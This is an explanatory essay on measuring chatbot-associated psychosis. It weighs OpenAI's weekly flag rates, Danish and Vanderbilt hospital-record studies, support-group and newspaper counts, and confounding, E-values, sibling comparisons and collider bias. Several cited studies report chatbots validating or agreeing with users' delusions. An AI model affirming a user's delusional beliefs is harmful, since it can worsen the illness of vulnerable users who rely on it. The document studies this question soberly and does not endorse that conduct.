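The last group is a tenth of the 60, so Alexander put the strict incidence at 1 in 100,000 a year. Among 900 million people, the loose figure would mean 90,000 cases a year and the strict one 9,000.

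Asking people about their acquaintances is a reasonable way to look for something rare, and Alexander tested the method. He asked how many of the same contacts were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels). This suggests that 150 contacts is a reasonable estimate. But people are much less likely to know about a friend's delusions, or whether a chatbot was involved, than to know a friend's name.

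Alexander acknowledges that friends would miss some cases and that his readers are not typical. They use AI more than most people and are more open to speculative ideas, but they are also richer and better educated, and he guesses that these differences roughly cancel out. He thinks it unlikely that many respondents reported the same person. He knew of no other attempt when he made the estimate, and he offers it only as an order of magnitude.

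If the 77 cases built up over two years instead of one, the yearly rate is half as high. The strict figure rests on six people, and chance alone could have made that two or 13. It also depends on what respondents mentioned. If one of the six had an earlier illness that the respondent did not know about, that case is in the wrong group.

The strict figure of one case per 100,000 a year is less than 4% of the pooled base rate of 26.6. Among 623,400 people, about 166 would have a first psychotic episode in a year regardless of chatbots, and if a third of them used one every day, 55 would be daily users. Coincidence could easily produce six cases that friends blamed on AI. However, the strict figure leaves out people with risk factors, whom the base rate includes, so the comparison makes AI psychosis look rarer than it should. Adding the 19 people with a risk factor but no earlier psychosis brings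 the total to 25 of the 60, or about 4 per 100,000. That is about 15% of the base rate, and 25 is still fewer than the 55 daily users who would have a first episode anyway.

Chatbots may still have caused the six cases. If they caused all six, and Alexander's strict rate is right, the overall incidence would rise only from 26.6 to 27.6. The survey could not have detected such an increase because it did not cover psychosis unrelated to AI. Detecting it would have required counting every first episode among the contacts and comparing heavy chatbot users with the others.

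### Large counts and high base rates

A large number of cases doesn't by itself prove harm. If a third of users talk to a chatbot daily, chance would produce 80,000 people a year who fall ill within a day of talking to one, so a newspaper could find 10,000 such people even if chatbots made no one ill.

A high base rate also doesn't prove that chatbots are safe. If they caused 5,000 first episodes of psychosis a year among 900 million users, the total would rise from 239,000 to 244,000, or by about 2%. Random variation would not hide this increase, since it would rarely move the total by more than about 1,000 in a perfect count. But nobody knows the base rate precisely enough to detect the increase. The confidence interval around the pooled rate alone spans 87,000 cases, so neither total would be surprising.

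Small numbers of known cases have the same ambiguity. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found 28 patients with AI psychosis in the records of one American medical centre, 17 of them in a first episode. Suppose worldwide publicity had brought to light 40 well-documented first episodes among daily users in a year. If chatbots had no effect, those 40 would be one in 2,000 of the 80,000 coincidental cases. If chatbots caused 5,000 extra cases, they would be one in 2,125 of the 85,000 total. Nobody knows the reporting rate anywhere near that precisely, so the 40 cases are about equally consistent with no effect and with thousands of extra cases.

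Case counts can be convincing when an illness is rare enough. If a disease normally struck one person in a hundred million each year, we would expect nine cases a year among 900 million users, and 60 confirmed cases in a year would be strong evidence that something was wrong. Psychosis is more than 20,000 times as common as that, so 60 cases of it would not be strong evidence.

A better approach for psychosis is to look at a smaller group of users. Suppose that all 5,000 extra episodes occurred among the heaviest 1% of users, who number nine million. At the pooled rate, that group would have about 2,400 first episodes without any effect and about 7,400 with it. The extra episodes would raise the total among all users by only 2%, but they would triple the number in this group, which is a large enough change to stand out even if the base rate is quite uncertain. To detect it, researchers would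 need to know how much people used chatbots, including those who never fell ill.

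## Judging counts from companies, hospital records and personal reports

Counts of AI-associated psychosis come from hospital notes, newspapers, a support group and OpenAI's analysis of conversations. All of them miss some cases, and most include people who shouldn't be counted. To interpret such a count, we need to know who could have been included, who was, and which total to divide it by.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

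The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that around 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, some of whom are in both groups.

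The count could include anyone who used ChatGPT that week, so it covers far more people than any hospital's. A user was counted if OpenAI's detection system flagged something they wrote. The system looks for signs of serious illness but also for milder ones, such as isolated delusions. It might also flag a novelist writing about a paranoid character, or someone asking about a brother's delusions. OpenAI therefore wrote of "possible" signs, but Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* left out that word and reported that 0.07% of users "show signs of psychosis or mania".

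The figure also can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the illness, since it includes people who fell ill years before they first used it. If 0.5% of users have a psychotic disorder, the guess used earlier for relapses, then OpenAI's figure equals one user counted for every seven who have such a disorder. That ratio would not be surprising even if chatbots had no effect, because many of these people are well in any given week and others keep their symptoms to themselves.

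A weekly share is also not enough to work out how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same users showed signs every week, but about 29 million if they were different people each week.

### How many flagged users are ill

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its system flags some conversations wrongly, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Two properties of the test determine how bad the problem is. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill users whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of all other users whom it correctly leaves alone. The share of users flagged is then:

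> prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 0.02% of users are ill in a given week, and the system that flags them has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%. Among a million users, 200 are ill, and the system flags 180 of them. It also flags 0.05% of the other 999,800, or about 500 people. In total it flags about 680 users, or roughly 0.07%. About a quarter of those flagged are ill.

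Other combinations produce the same headline figure. All the values below are invented.

| Truly ill | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged per million users | Flagged and ill | Ill but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Any | 99.93% | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02% | 90% | 99.95% | 680 | 180 | 20 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 99.99% | 700 | 600 | 1,400 |

The true number of ill users could thus be less than a third of OpenAI's figure or nearly three times as high. The difference between the first and last rows is partly due to a change in specificity of 0.06 percentage points. OpenAI's post gives neither sensitivity nor specificity. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, but they were not judging whether the user was ill.

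False positives matter somewhat less for more common problems. OpenAI counts 1,500 users per million as showing signs of suicidal planning. At the same specificity of 99.95%, about 500 of them would be false positives, or a third instead of three quarters.

False flags matter more when someone uses the flags to study heavy use, because each message is another chance for an error. If the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000 as a sign of psychosis, then in a week it will flag about 0.01% of healthy people who send ten messages and about 1% of those who send a thousand. The healthy heavy users would then appear to have about a hundred times the risk of psychosis that the healthy light users have.

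Some outside evidence suggests that OpenAI's systems miss cases, although it concerns a different system, ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert came. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. If the system behind the 0.07% also needs weeks of material, it will miss people who fall ill quickly or write little.

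OpenAI has published only one figure for this share, so nobody can tell whether it is rising or falling. The company warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but that measures the chatbot's behaviour, not its users' health. When the first disturbing conversations were taking place, OpenAI did not yet search chats for signs of distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

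### What clinicians write down

Hospital records solve one of these problems because a clinician has examined the patient, but they include chatbot use only if somebody mentions it.

Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten likely misspellings of each, suggested by ChatGPT. Of 10.7 million notes, 181 contained one of these terms, and those notes concerned 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and judged that 38 patients may have come to harm. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to learn about their illness or feel less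 lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

If a quarter of these patients used chatbots, that would be about 13,500 people, and the search found fewer than 1% of them. The search would have missed a patient whose doctor wrote "Gemini" or "the AI". The 38 patients are therefore probably a small fraction of those whose illness involved a chatbot. But the researchers' criteria for harm also covered delusions *about* chatbots, and some of those patients might have been just as ill without one.

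The counts of 38 and 32 don't give a ratio of harm to benefit either, because a psychiatrist has much more reason to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion than that it kept another patient company. Østergaard and his colleagues do not treat the notes as evidence of causation. They also say the results don't give an incidence rate, because staff did not systematically ask patients about chatbots and the search terms were narrow.

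Bergson and colleagues used a similar method at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, on notes from December 2022 to April 2026, but kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. In 28 of them, chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis, their definition of AI psychosis. Another 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes. The other 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use.

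Two raters then assigned the 28 cases of AI psychosis to the roles proposed by Flathers, Roux and Torous, and a third settled disagreements. They counted 18 amplifier cases, six object cases, three catalyst cases and no coauthor cases, and one patient fitted none of the roles. The low catalyst count does not show that chatbots rarely make healthy people psychotic, because few of these patients had been healthy. Bergson and colleagues reserve the catalyst role for people who were healthy before, and 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication. If that history excludes a patient from the role, at most three cases could have been catalyst cases, however many episodes chatbots had set off.

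Patients in a first psychotic episode may also have had an earlier psychiatric illness. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode, and since only three of the 28 had no history of psychiatric medication, at least 14 of those 17 had such a history. By the same arithmetic, at least five of the 17 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Some of this history may come from the episode itself, if the records include drugs that doctors prescribed when the psychosis began.

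Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the study also began after clinicians at Vanderbilt noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. A hospital that starts counting because it noticed a cluster tends to find more cases than a hospital chosen at random.

### Why first episodes stand out at Vanderbilt

Among patients with AI psychosis, 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 17.6% (three of 17) of those with neutral chatbot use. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006), and it has at least three possible explanations.

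Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness are particularly vulnerable to chatbots that agree with them. Beliefs that are still forming may be easier to strengthen than beliefs held for years. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers" because the start of psychosis is confusing and they need to make sense of it.

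Her description fits reverse causation equally well. If the confusion of early psychosis leads people to consult a chatbot, patients in a first episode will have had more long conversations about their strange new ideas, whether or not those conversations made them worse. A patient who has lived with schizophrenia for fifteen years has less need to ask a chatbot what is happening to them.

The gap could also come from how clinicians take histories. When a patient like Daniel first arrives with psychosis, doctors ask what has changed in recent months and often speak to the family. They are less likely to ask an established patient about his phone use at a routine appointment. Patients with many appointments also have more chances to mention a chatbot in passing. If one note in a thousand contains a neutral remark about ChatGPT, a patient with five notes has a 0.5% chance of having one, compared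 with 18% for a patient with 200 notes. The neutral group would then consist mostly of long-term patients even if newer patients used chatbots just as much. Eight of its 17 members did have schizophrenia, compared with seven of the 28 with AI psychosis.

Only 28.5% of the patients with AI-related delusions but no documented chatbot use were in a first episode. This appears to count against the last explanation, because clinicians would presumably record a delusion about AI at any stage of illness. But "no documented use" may mean that nobody asked. If clinicians ask more questions at a first presentation, they will discover more chatbot use there, and some of those patients will move from the delusions-only group into the AI psychosis group. I would not rule out any of the three explanations on this evidence, and all could be partly true.

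The Psychiatric News headline also reverses the statistic. The 60.7% is the share of patients with AI psychosis who were in a first episode, but the headline describes the share of first-episode patients who had AI psychosis. If Vanderbilt treated 2,000 patients in a first episode and 8,000 with an established illness, AI psychosis affected 0.85% of the first group (17 of 2,000) and 0.14% of the second (11 of 8,000). If the groups were instead 7,000 and 3,000, the shares would be 0.24% and 0.37%, and patients with an established illness would be at greater risk. The first split is probably closer to the truth, but the headline is right only if the actual split was something like that.

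### Percentages that look alike

Bergson and colleagues divide their 28 patients by 215,712 to get 0.013% and write that this "converges with" OpenAI's figures. The table shows what each percentage measures and gives the equivalent figure for Denmark.

| Source | Percentage | What it counts | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's weekly users | One week |
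| OpenAI | 0.01% | Messages with such signs | ChatGPT messages | Not stated |
| Østergaard and colleagues | 0.07% | Patients with possible harm of any kind from chatbots | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region | 33 months |
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Patients whose psychosis chatbot use apparently worsened | Patients receiving mental health care at one centre | 40 months |

The OpenAI figure closest to 0.013% is a share of messages. OpenAI's other figure, 0.07%, is the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT contributed, while Bergson and colleagues count only patients for whom it apparently did. If 0.07% of Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients showed such signs each week, that would be 151 people a week. Over the 176 weeks of the study, the total would be between 151, if they were the same people every week, and about 26,600, if they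 were always different. Bergson and colleagues found 28. Because the two counts measure different things, this gap does not contradict OpenAI's figure, and a match would not have confirmed it. The Danish share matches OpenAI's 0.07% almost exactly, but this is a coincidence.

The Vanderbilt denominator is unclear. Bergson and colleagues describe the 0.013% once as a share of patients receiving mental health care and once as a share of patients diagnosed with psychosis. Psychiatric News gives the first description, which fits the size of the number better. If 5% of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate of AI psychosis among that 5% would be 0.26%, twenty times as high.

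### Reports from users, relatives and newspapers

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that AI has harmed them or someone close to them, collects accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the accounts that arrived between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and reports with too little detail left 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185, and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

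People could enter this count only if they had heard of the group and already blamed a chatbot. The count has no denominator, and Morrin and colleagues say their findings should not be read as suggesting prevalence or providing evidence of causality. The accounts are more useful for showing what can go wrong and how much a description depends on who gives it.

Of the users who reported on themselves, 54.7% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% in the accounts by other people. According to a footnote to the last table, the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% includes only cases where someone volunteered the information. It therefore doesn't show that chatbots mostly harm people with no psychiatric history. If the true share in those accounts were also 54.7%, about 49 of the 90 people would have had a diagnosis, not eight.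 The combined figure of 32.4% pools people who were asked about diagnoses with people who were not, so it is not a good estimate for either group.

Relatives may also not know about an illness that began before they met the person or that the person hid. Relatives suspected a new mental illness in 58.9% of their accounts, compared with 31.6% for users. In about a quarter of cases, even the trained raters initially disagreed on whether an account described a new illness.

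The two sets of accounts probably also describe different kinds of cases. People who are certain their delusions are true are unlikely to report them as harm, and raters noted a loss of insight in 60% of the second-hand accounts but only 22% of the first-hand ones. Relatives also described intensive use about twice as often as users did (31% against 15%), meaning use during most waking hours or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. All eight reported recoveries came from users themselves, while the four reported deaths by suicide necessarily came from other people.

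Newspapers select even more strongly for severity. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 71 English and French articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 61 outcomes Chung and colleagues could classify, 35 were deaths by suicide and 12 were psychiatric hospitalisations. They call the 61 "cases", but since there were only 36 cases, the 61 must be articles, and a death that five newspapers covered would count five times. By contrast, about 2% of the Human Line accounts described a suicide.

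Among articles about minors, 19 of 21 described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. This does not show that chatbots are more dangerous to teenagers, because newspapers are much more likely to cover a teenager's death than a teenager's week in hospital. Of the 61 articles, 34 drew on chat logs or screenshots, and only one drew on police or medical documents. A chat log can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the user was already ill or had stopped taking medication.

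### How publicity raises the count

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents depends on how much people use the technology, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely people are to notice and report that harm. Publicity can change that likelihood within weeks.

Suppose that 10,000 people a month have a first psychotic episode soon after long conversations with a chatbot, all by coincidence. Before AI psychosis makes the news, one case in 2,000 reaches a journalist or support group, so there are five reports a month. Then families read about it, recognise what happened to a relative, search the relative's phone and find an online reporting form. If one case in 200 now gets reported, there are 50 reports a month, although nobody's risk has changed. Some of the new reports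 will concern old cases, so even a graph by date of illness can show a rise that began before the publicity. Recent events are also easier to remember and report than older ones, which could help explain why the illnesses in the Human Line accounts cluster in mid-2025, just before and after the form opened.

Publicity can also add entries to a database directly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They used an AI model to estimate how many cases each entry represented, which gave a total for 2025 of between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in estimated cases came from two entries about general claims, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many users show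 signs of suicidal thinking. In a similar database run by the OECD, 77 entries matched for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

To separate use from harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to all the main chatbots and every week from January 2024, which gave 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, even though their number rose.

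This is the right way to set up the problem, but the inputs are weak. Because the 0.15% stays constant, the threefold rise in conversations reflects only the growth in users. The falling share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that those error rates do not represent ordinary use. A bad response also does not necessarily injure anyone. Mengesha and colleagues give only 59% weight to their conclusion that use is growing while harm per conversation falls.

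### What a count with a denominator would need

Existing laws will not provide such a count. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU requires some AI companies to report serious incidents, but does not require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law and one that takes effect in New York in 2027 cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI systems, so they would not cover one user's psychotic episode.

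A useful system would start with a population rather than with complaints about chatbots. For example, psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants, could register every first psychotic episode under one definition, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot. Clinicians would then ask every patient the same questions about which chatbots they had used, for how many hours in each recent month, and when their first symptoms appeared. For suicides, researchers can't interview the person who died, so they would need usage records for every case in the region, not only those where the family had found a disturbing chat.

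The system would also have to measure chatbot use among people who stayed well. Suppose the region had 300 first episodes in a year, 30 of them in people who used a chatbot for more than two hours a day. If 10% of comparable residents used one that much, 30 is the number expected by chance. If only 2% did, the expected number is six, and 30 would be a strong warning sign.

OpenAI already has much of this information. Its first report on teenage users, as summarised by 凤凰网, says they use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that under 2% use it for more than three hours continuously. OpenAI could therefore also publish person-years at each level of use, by age, country and model version. At present, hospitals don't know how much most of their patients used a chatbot, and OpenAI doesn't know which of its users fell ill.

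Researchers would still have to check what share of cases the system catches, and whether that share changes. They could do this by interviewing a random sample of patients whose records do not mention chatbots. Suppose clinicians recorded heavy chatbot use for 50% of the patients who used chatbots heavily, and this rose to 90% after a wave of headlines. The count would rise by 80% even if the number of ill patients stayed the same.

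## Checking whether earlier illness explains the association

Suppose such a register showed more first episodes than expected among people who use chatbots for more than two hours a day. Chatbots could still be harmless, because these people may have been at higher risk before they used one. Someone with severe depression might turn to a chatbot for company and also be more likely than average to develop psychosis, with or without the chatbot.

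### What might raise both chatbot use and psychosis

Epidemiologists often start with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here the possible arrow being tested runs from chatbot use to psychosis, and a confounder has arrows to both. Researchers can block the path through the confounder by comparing people who are alike on it, as Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*.

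Earlier psychiatric illness is the most obvious possible confounder. Sleep loss and drug use are also possible confounders, and either could have affected Daniel's case. So is isolation, which leaves people with fewer humans to talk to and may raise the risk of psychosis. Relatives of people with schizophrenia have a higher risk of developing it, and may share traits, such as social withdrawal, that make a chatbot appealing.

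Some evidence links illness with chatbot use. In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* (2026), 66.2% of 511 psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong had used general chatbots for emotional concerns, though the survey had no comparison group. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) compared Americans aged 18 to 25 who scored high and low on a questionnaire about possible early signs of psychosis. Among AI users, 22.0% of high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of low scorers. High scorers were no more likely to have ever used AI, and the difference in the share who had sessions of over half an hour was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is unadjusted, and a single survey can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

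### An association with no effect behind it

A gap of that size is enough to create a misleading association. In an invented population of a million adults, chatbots have no effect on anyone, and 5% of the adults have had a psychiatric illness other than psychosis. Of that 5%, 20% use a chatbot for more than two hours a day, compared with 10% of everyone else. People with an earlier illness also have ten times the incidence of first psychotic episodes, 200 per 100,000 person-years instead of 20.

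| | Intensive users | Their first episodes in a year | Other people | Their first episodes in a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier illness | 10,000 | 20 | 40,000 | 80 | 1 |
| No earlier illness | 95,000 | 19 | 855,000 | 171 | 1 |
| Everyone | 105,000 | 39 | 895,000 | 251 | 1.3 |

The crude comparison, in the last row, gives 37 episodes per 100,000 among intensive users and 28 among other people, a relative risk of 1.3. The rates differ because 9.5% of intensive users have an earlier illness, compared with 4.5% of other people. Splitting the population by earlier illness, which epidemiologists call stratifying, removes the association completely.

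One confounder of this size could not make chatbots appear to double the risk. Adding a second, equally common and equally strong, would raise the crude relative risk to about 1.8 if the two were independent and their effects multiplied. With five candidates, confounding alone could plausibly produce an alarmingly high relative risk.

### A survey of 20,847 adults

The largest survey on this question measured depression rather than psychosis. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed responses from 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025. Respondents rated nine symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks, giving a total score from 0 to 27. Among people who used AI daily, 32.0% scored 10 or more, which counts as at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of the rest.

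After adjustment, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). The odds are the number of people with depression divided by the number without it. Because depression is common in this survey, the odds ratio is higher than the relative risk, which would be about 1.2.

Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. Adding social media use to their models of depression scores made little difference, so AI use was not just a proxy for time spent online. But they had no information on earlier psychiatric diagnoses and did not adjust for isolation, drug use or family risk. They call the results "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use AI more, and add that both this explanation and the reverse may be wrong.

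People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the depression scale than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI caused depression, one might expect the heaviest users to have the highest scores, though the two estimates are too imprecise to rule that out. Personal use was associated with depression, but use for work or school was not. That could mean personal conversations do harm, or that depressed people have more of them.

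### Restriction and adjustment

The simplest way to deal with earlier illness is to study only people who have never been ill. This works if the records are complete. Suppose that in the invented million, doctors have recorded only half of the earlier illnesses. The people with no recorded history then include 25,000 who have been ill, and the relative risk among the apparently healthy is 1.2, so the restriction has removed only part of the false association. Restricting the study also leaves out the people whom chatbots seem most likely to harm, so even a perfect study of this kind can't show whether chatbots are safe for them.

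Adjustment keeps everyone in the study. Researchers calculate the relative risk within each group of people with the same history and combine the results, or use a statistical model that does something similar for many variables at once. Adjustment fails in the same way as restriction if the history is missing or wrong.

Earlier illness could also explain the association between cannabis and psychosis. *Gone to Pot*, a review, describes a study of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which adjusting for psychotic symptoms at age 11 reduced the risk associated with cannabis by 31%. The remaining association was no longer statistically significant, but most of it was still there, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use* (2006) reports that regular cannabis users in several larger and smaller cohorts had two to three times the risk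 of psychosis after adjustment.

Adjusting for more variables can sometimes increase bias. Inoue and colleagues favour adjusting for everything that precedes the exposure and affects the exposure, the illness or both, except variables that affect only the exposure. An employer's free chatbot subscription might be one of these exceptions. Adjusting for it would remove a reason for heavy use that is unrelated to illness, so illness and isolation would account for more of the remaining differences in use, which could bias the result more.

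### Why adjusting for sleep loss can hide a real effect

Adjusting for sleep loss is risky because sleep loss can be either a confounder or a step in how a chatbot does harm. Suppose two groups of 100,000 people are alike until one group starts using a chatbot for more than two hours a day. The resulting late nights raise the share of that group with severe sleep loss from 10% to 40%, and severe sleep loss raises the incidence of psychosis from 20 to 80 per 100,000.

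The intensive users then have 44 first episodes in a year, and the other group has 26. The chatbot caused all 18 extra episodes. But both groups have an incidence of 80 among people with severe sleep loss and 20 among everyone else. A researcher who adjusts for sleep will find a relative risk of 1 and conclude that the chatbot is harmless.

If the insomnia had come first and led to the chats, the data could look exactly the same, and the adjusted result would be right. No statistical test on these figures can distinguish the two cases, so researchers need to know how people slept before their heavy use began and adjust for that. If researchers measured sleep and chatbot use only once, it is best to report the results both with and without the adjustment.

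### Comparing siblings

Some confounders, such as genetic risk or an unhappy childhood, are hard to measure, but siblings share much of both. Full siblings share about half of their genetic variation, and identical twins share essentially all of it. If people who use a chatbot for hours a day are no more likely to fall ill than their siblings who rarely use one, family background may explain an association seen among unrelated people.

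*Do natural experiments have an important future* (2019) reports that a large comparison of siblings found no support for the idea that smoking in pregnancy causes bipolar disorder or schizophrenia in the child. It suggests that family factors had contributed to earlier findings of a link.

But siblings also differ in ways the comparison doesn't remove. One brother may have spent his nights with a chatbot because he was taking stimulants or had just lost his job. The comparison also relies on families with at least two children whose chatbot use differs, so its results may not apply to other people, as *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* discusses.

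Poor measurement is a less obvious problem, and probably a serious one for chatbots, because people are bad at estimating their own hours of use. Errors weaken any association, but they weaken it more between siblings. Siblings' true habits tend to be similar, so more of the apparent difference between them is error. In a simple linear model, the share of the true effect that remains is:

> (reliability − sibling correlation) / (1 − sibling correlation)

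Reliability is the share of the variation in reported use that is real. If it is 0.7, and siblings' reported hours have a correlation of 0.4, a comparison of siblings finds half the true effect, while a comparison of unrelated people finds 70% of it. A researcher could easily mistake the difference for family confounding. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated this situation using 2,000 pairs of siblings, with a real effect and no family confounding. About 90% of the simulations still produced statistically significant evidence of family confounding. When reliability and correlation were both 0.6, the effect disappeared among siblings.

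### Negative controls

Another approach is to look for an association that can't be causal. A *negative control outcome* is one that the exposure can't affect but that has the same confounders as the illness. For example, Daniel's chats this spring can't have caused the schizophrenia his mother developed in 1995. If intensive users are more likely than others to have a mother with schizophrenia, family risk must differ between the groups, and it could explain some of the users' own illness. A *negative control exposure* replaces chatbot use with something that attracts similar people but does not cause psychosis.

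Good negative controls are hard to find because they must meet two conditions. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, require that there is no causal link and that the control shares the relevant biases. Late-night online poker seems to meet the second condition as a control exposure, because it also attracts people who are awake and alone. But it may fail the first, because it also keeps them from sleeping and so might itself cause psychosis. Family illness easily meets the first condition but does not capture drug use that began last year.

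Negative controls are better at detecting bias than at ruling it out, because a reassuring result can also mislead. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that two biases may cancel out in the control but not in the main comparison, and that a small bias in one can accompany a large bias in the other. An alarming result may come from how a study recruited people rather than from confounding. Bots and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance what will count as no association.

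### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

If an important confounder remains unmeasured, researchers can at least calculate how strong it would need to be. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, call the answer the E-value. For a relative risk (RR) above 1, it is:

> E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 2, this gives 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden confounder could explain the whole association if, after adjustment for the measured variables, it were associated with both intensive use and psychosis by a factor of 3.4 each. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

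VanderWeele and Ding also give a formula for the most that a particular confounder could inflate a relative risk:

> maximum inflation = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

In this formula, *a* is how many times the confounder multiplies the risk of illness, and *b* is how many times more common the confounder is among exposed people than among others. In the invented million, *a* is 10 and *b* is 2.1, so the confounder could inflate the relative risk by a factor of at most 1.9. The actual factor was only 1.3, because few people had an earlier illness. The formula also implies that a confounder twice as common among intensive users as among others could never fully explain a relative risk of 2, however much it raised the risk of illness.

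The E-value for the survey by Perlis and colleagues is much lower. The usual approximation for common outcomes starts with the square root of the odds ratio, which is 1.14 here and gives an E-value of 1.5. The lower end of the confidence interval gives an E-value of about 1.35. Past depression makes present depression far more than 1.5 times as likely, so even a modest link between past depression and daily AI use would be enough to explain the whole result.

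No E-value is large enough to prove causation. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, add that even a large E-value is weak evidence when several confounders are unmeasured, and that data missing three or four important confounders are probably unsuitable for the question. A study of chatbots and psychosis would have this problem if it lacked information on earlier illness, isolation, drug use and family risk. E-values also address only confounding, not errors in measuring chatbot use or bias in selecting participants.

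### Studies that include only patients

Studying only psychiatric patients can create an association that does not exist in the population, because it selects people by whether they are in care. This can happen even though all the patients are ill and have records.

Suppose 1% of a million people have a psychotic disorder and 10% use chatbots intensively, with no connection between the two. Half of those with psychosis are in psychiatric care. Among people without psychosis, 4% of intensive users are in care, often for anxiety or loneliness, compared with 2% of the rest. Among the patients, 11% of intensive users have psychosis, compared with 20% of the others, so chatbots appear to protect against psychosis.

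The error can also go the other way. If disturbing chat logs prompt families to seek help, 80% of intensive users with psychosis might be in care instead of half. If 2% of everyone without psychosis were in care, 29% of the patients who used chatbots intensively would have psychosis, compared with 20% of other patients, as before. Chatbots would then appear dangerous. In both versions, the association arises because illness and chatbot use both affect who becomes a patient. Epidemiologists call this *collider bias* because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from illness and chatbot use meet at the same variable.

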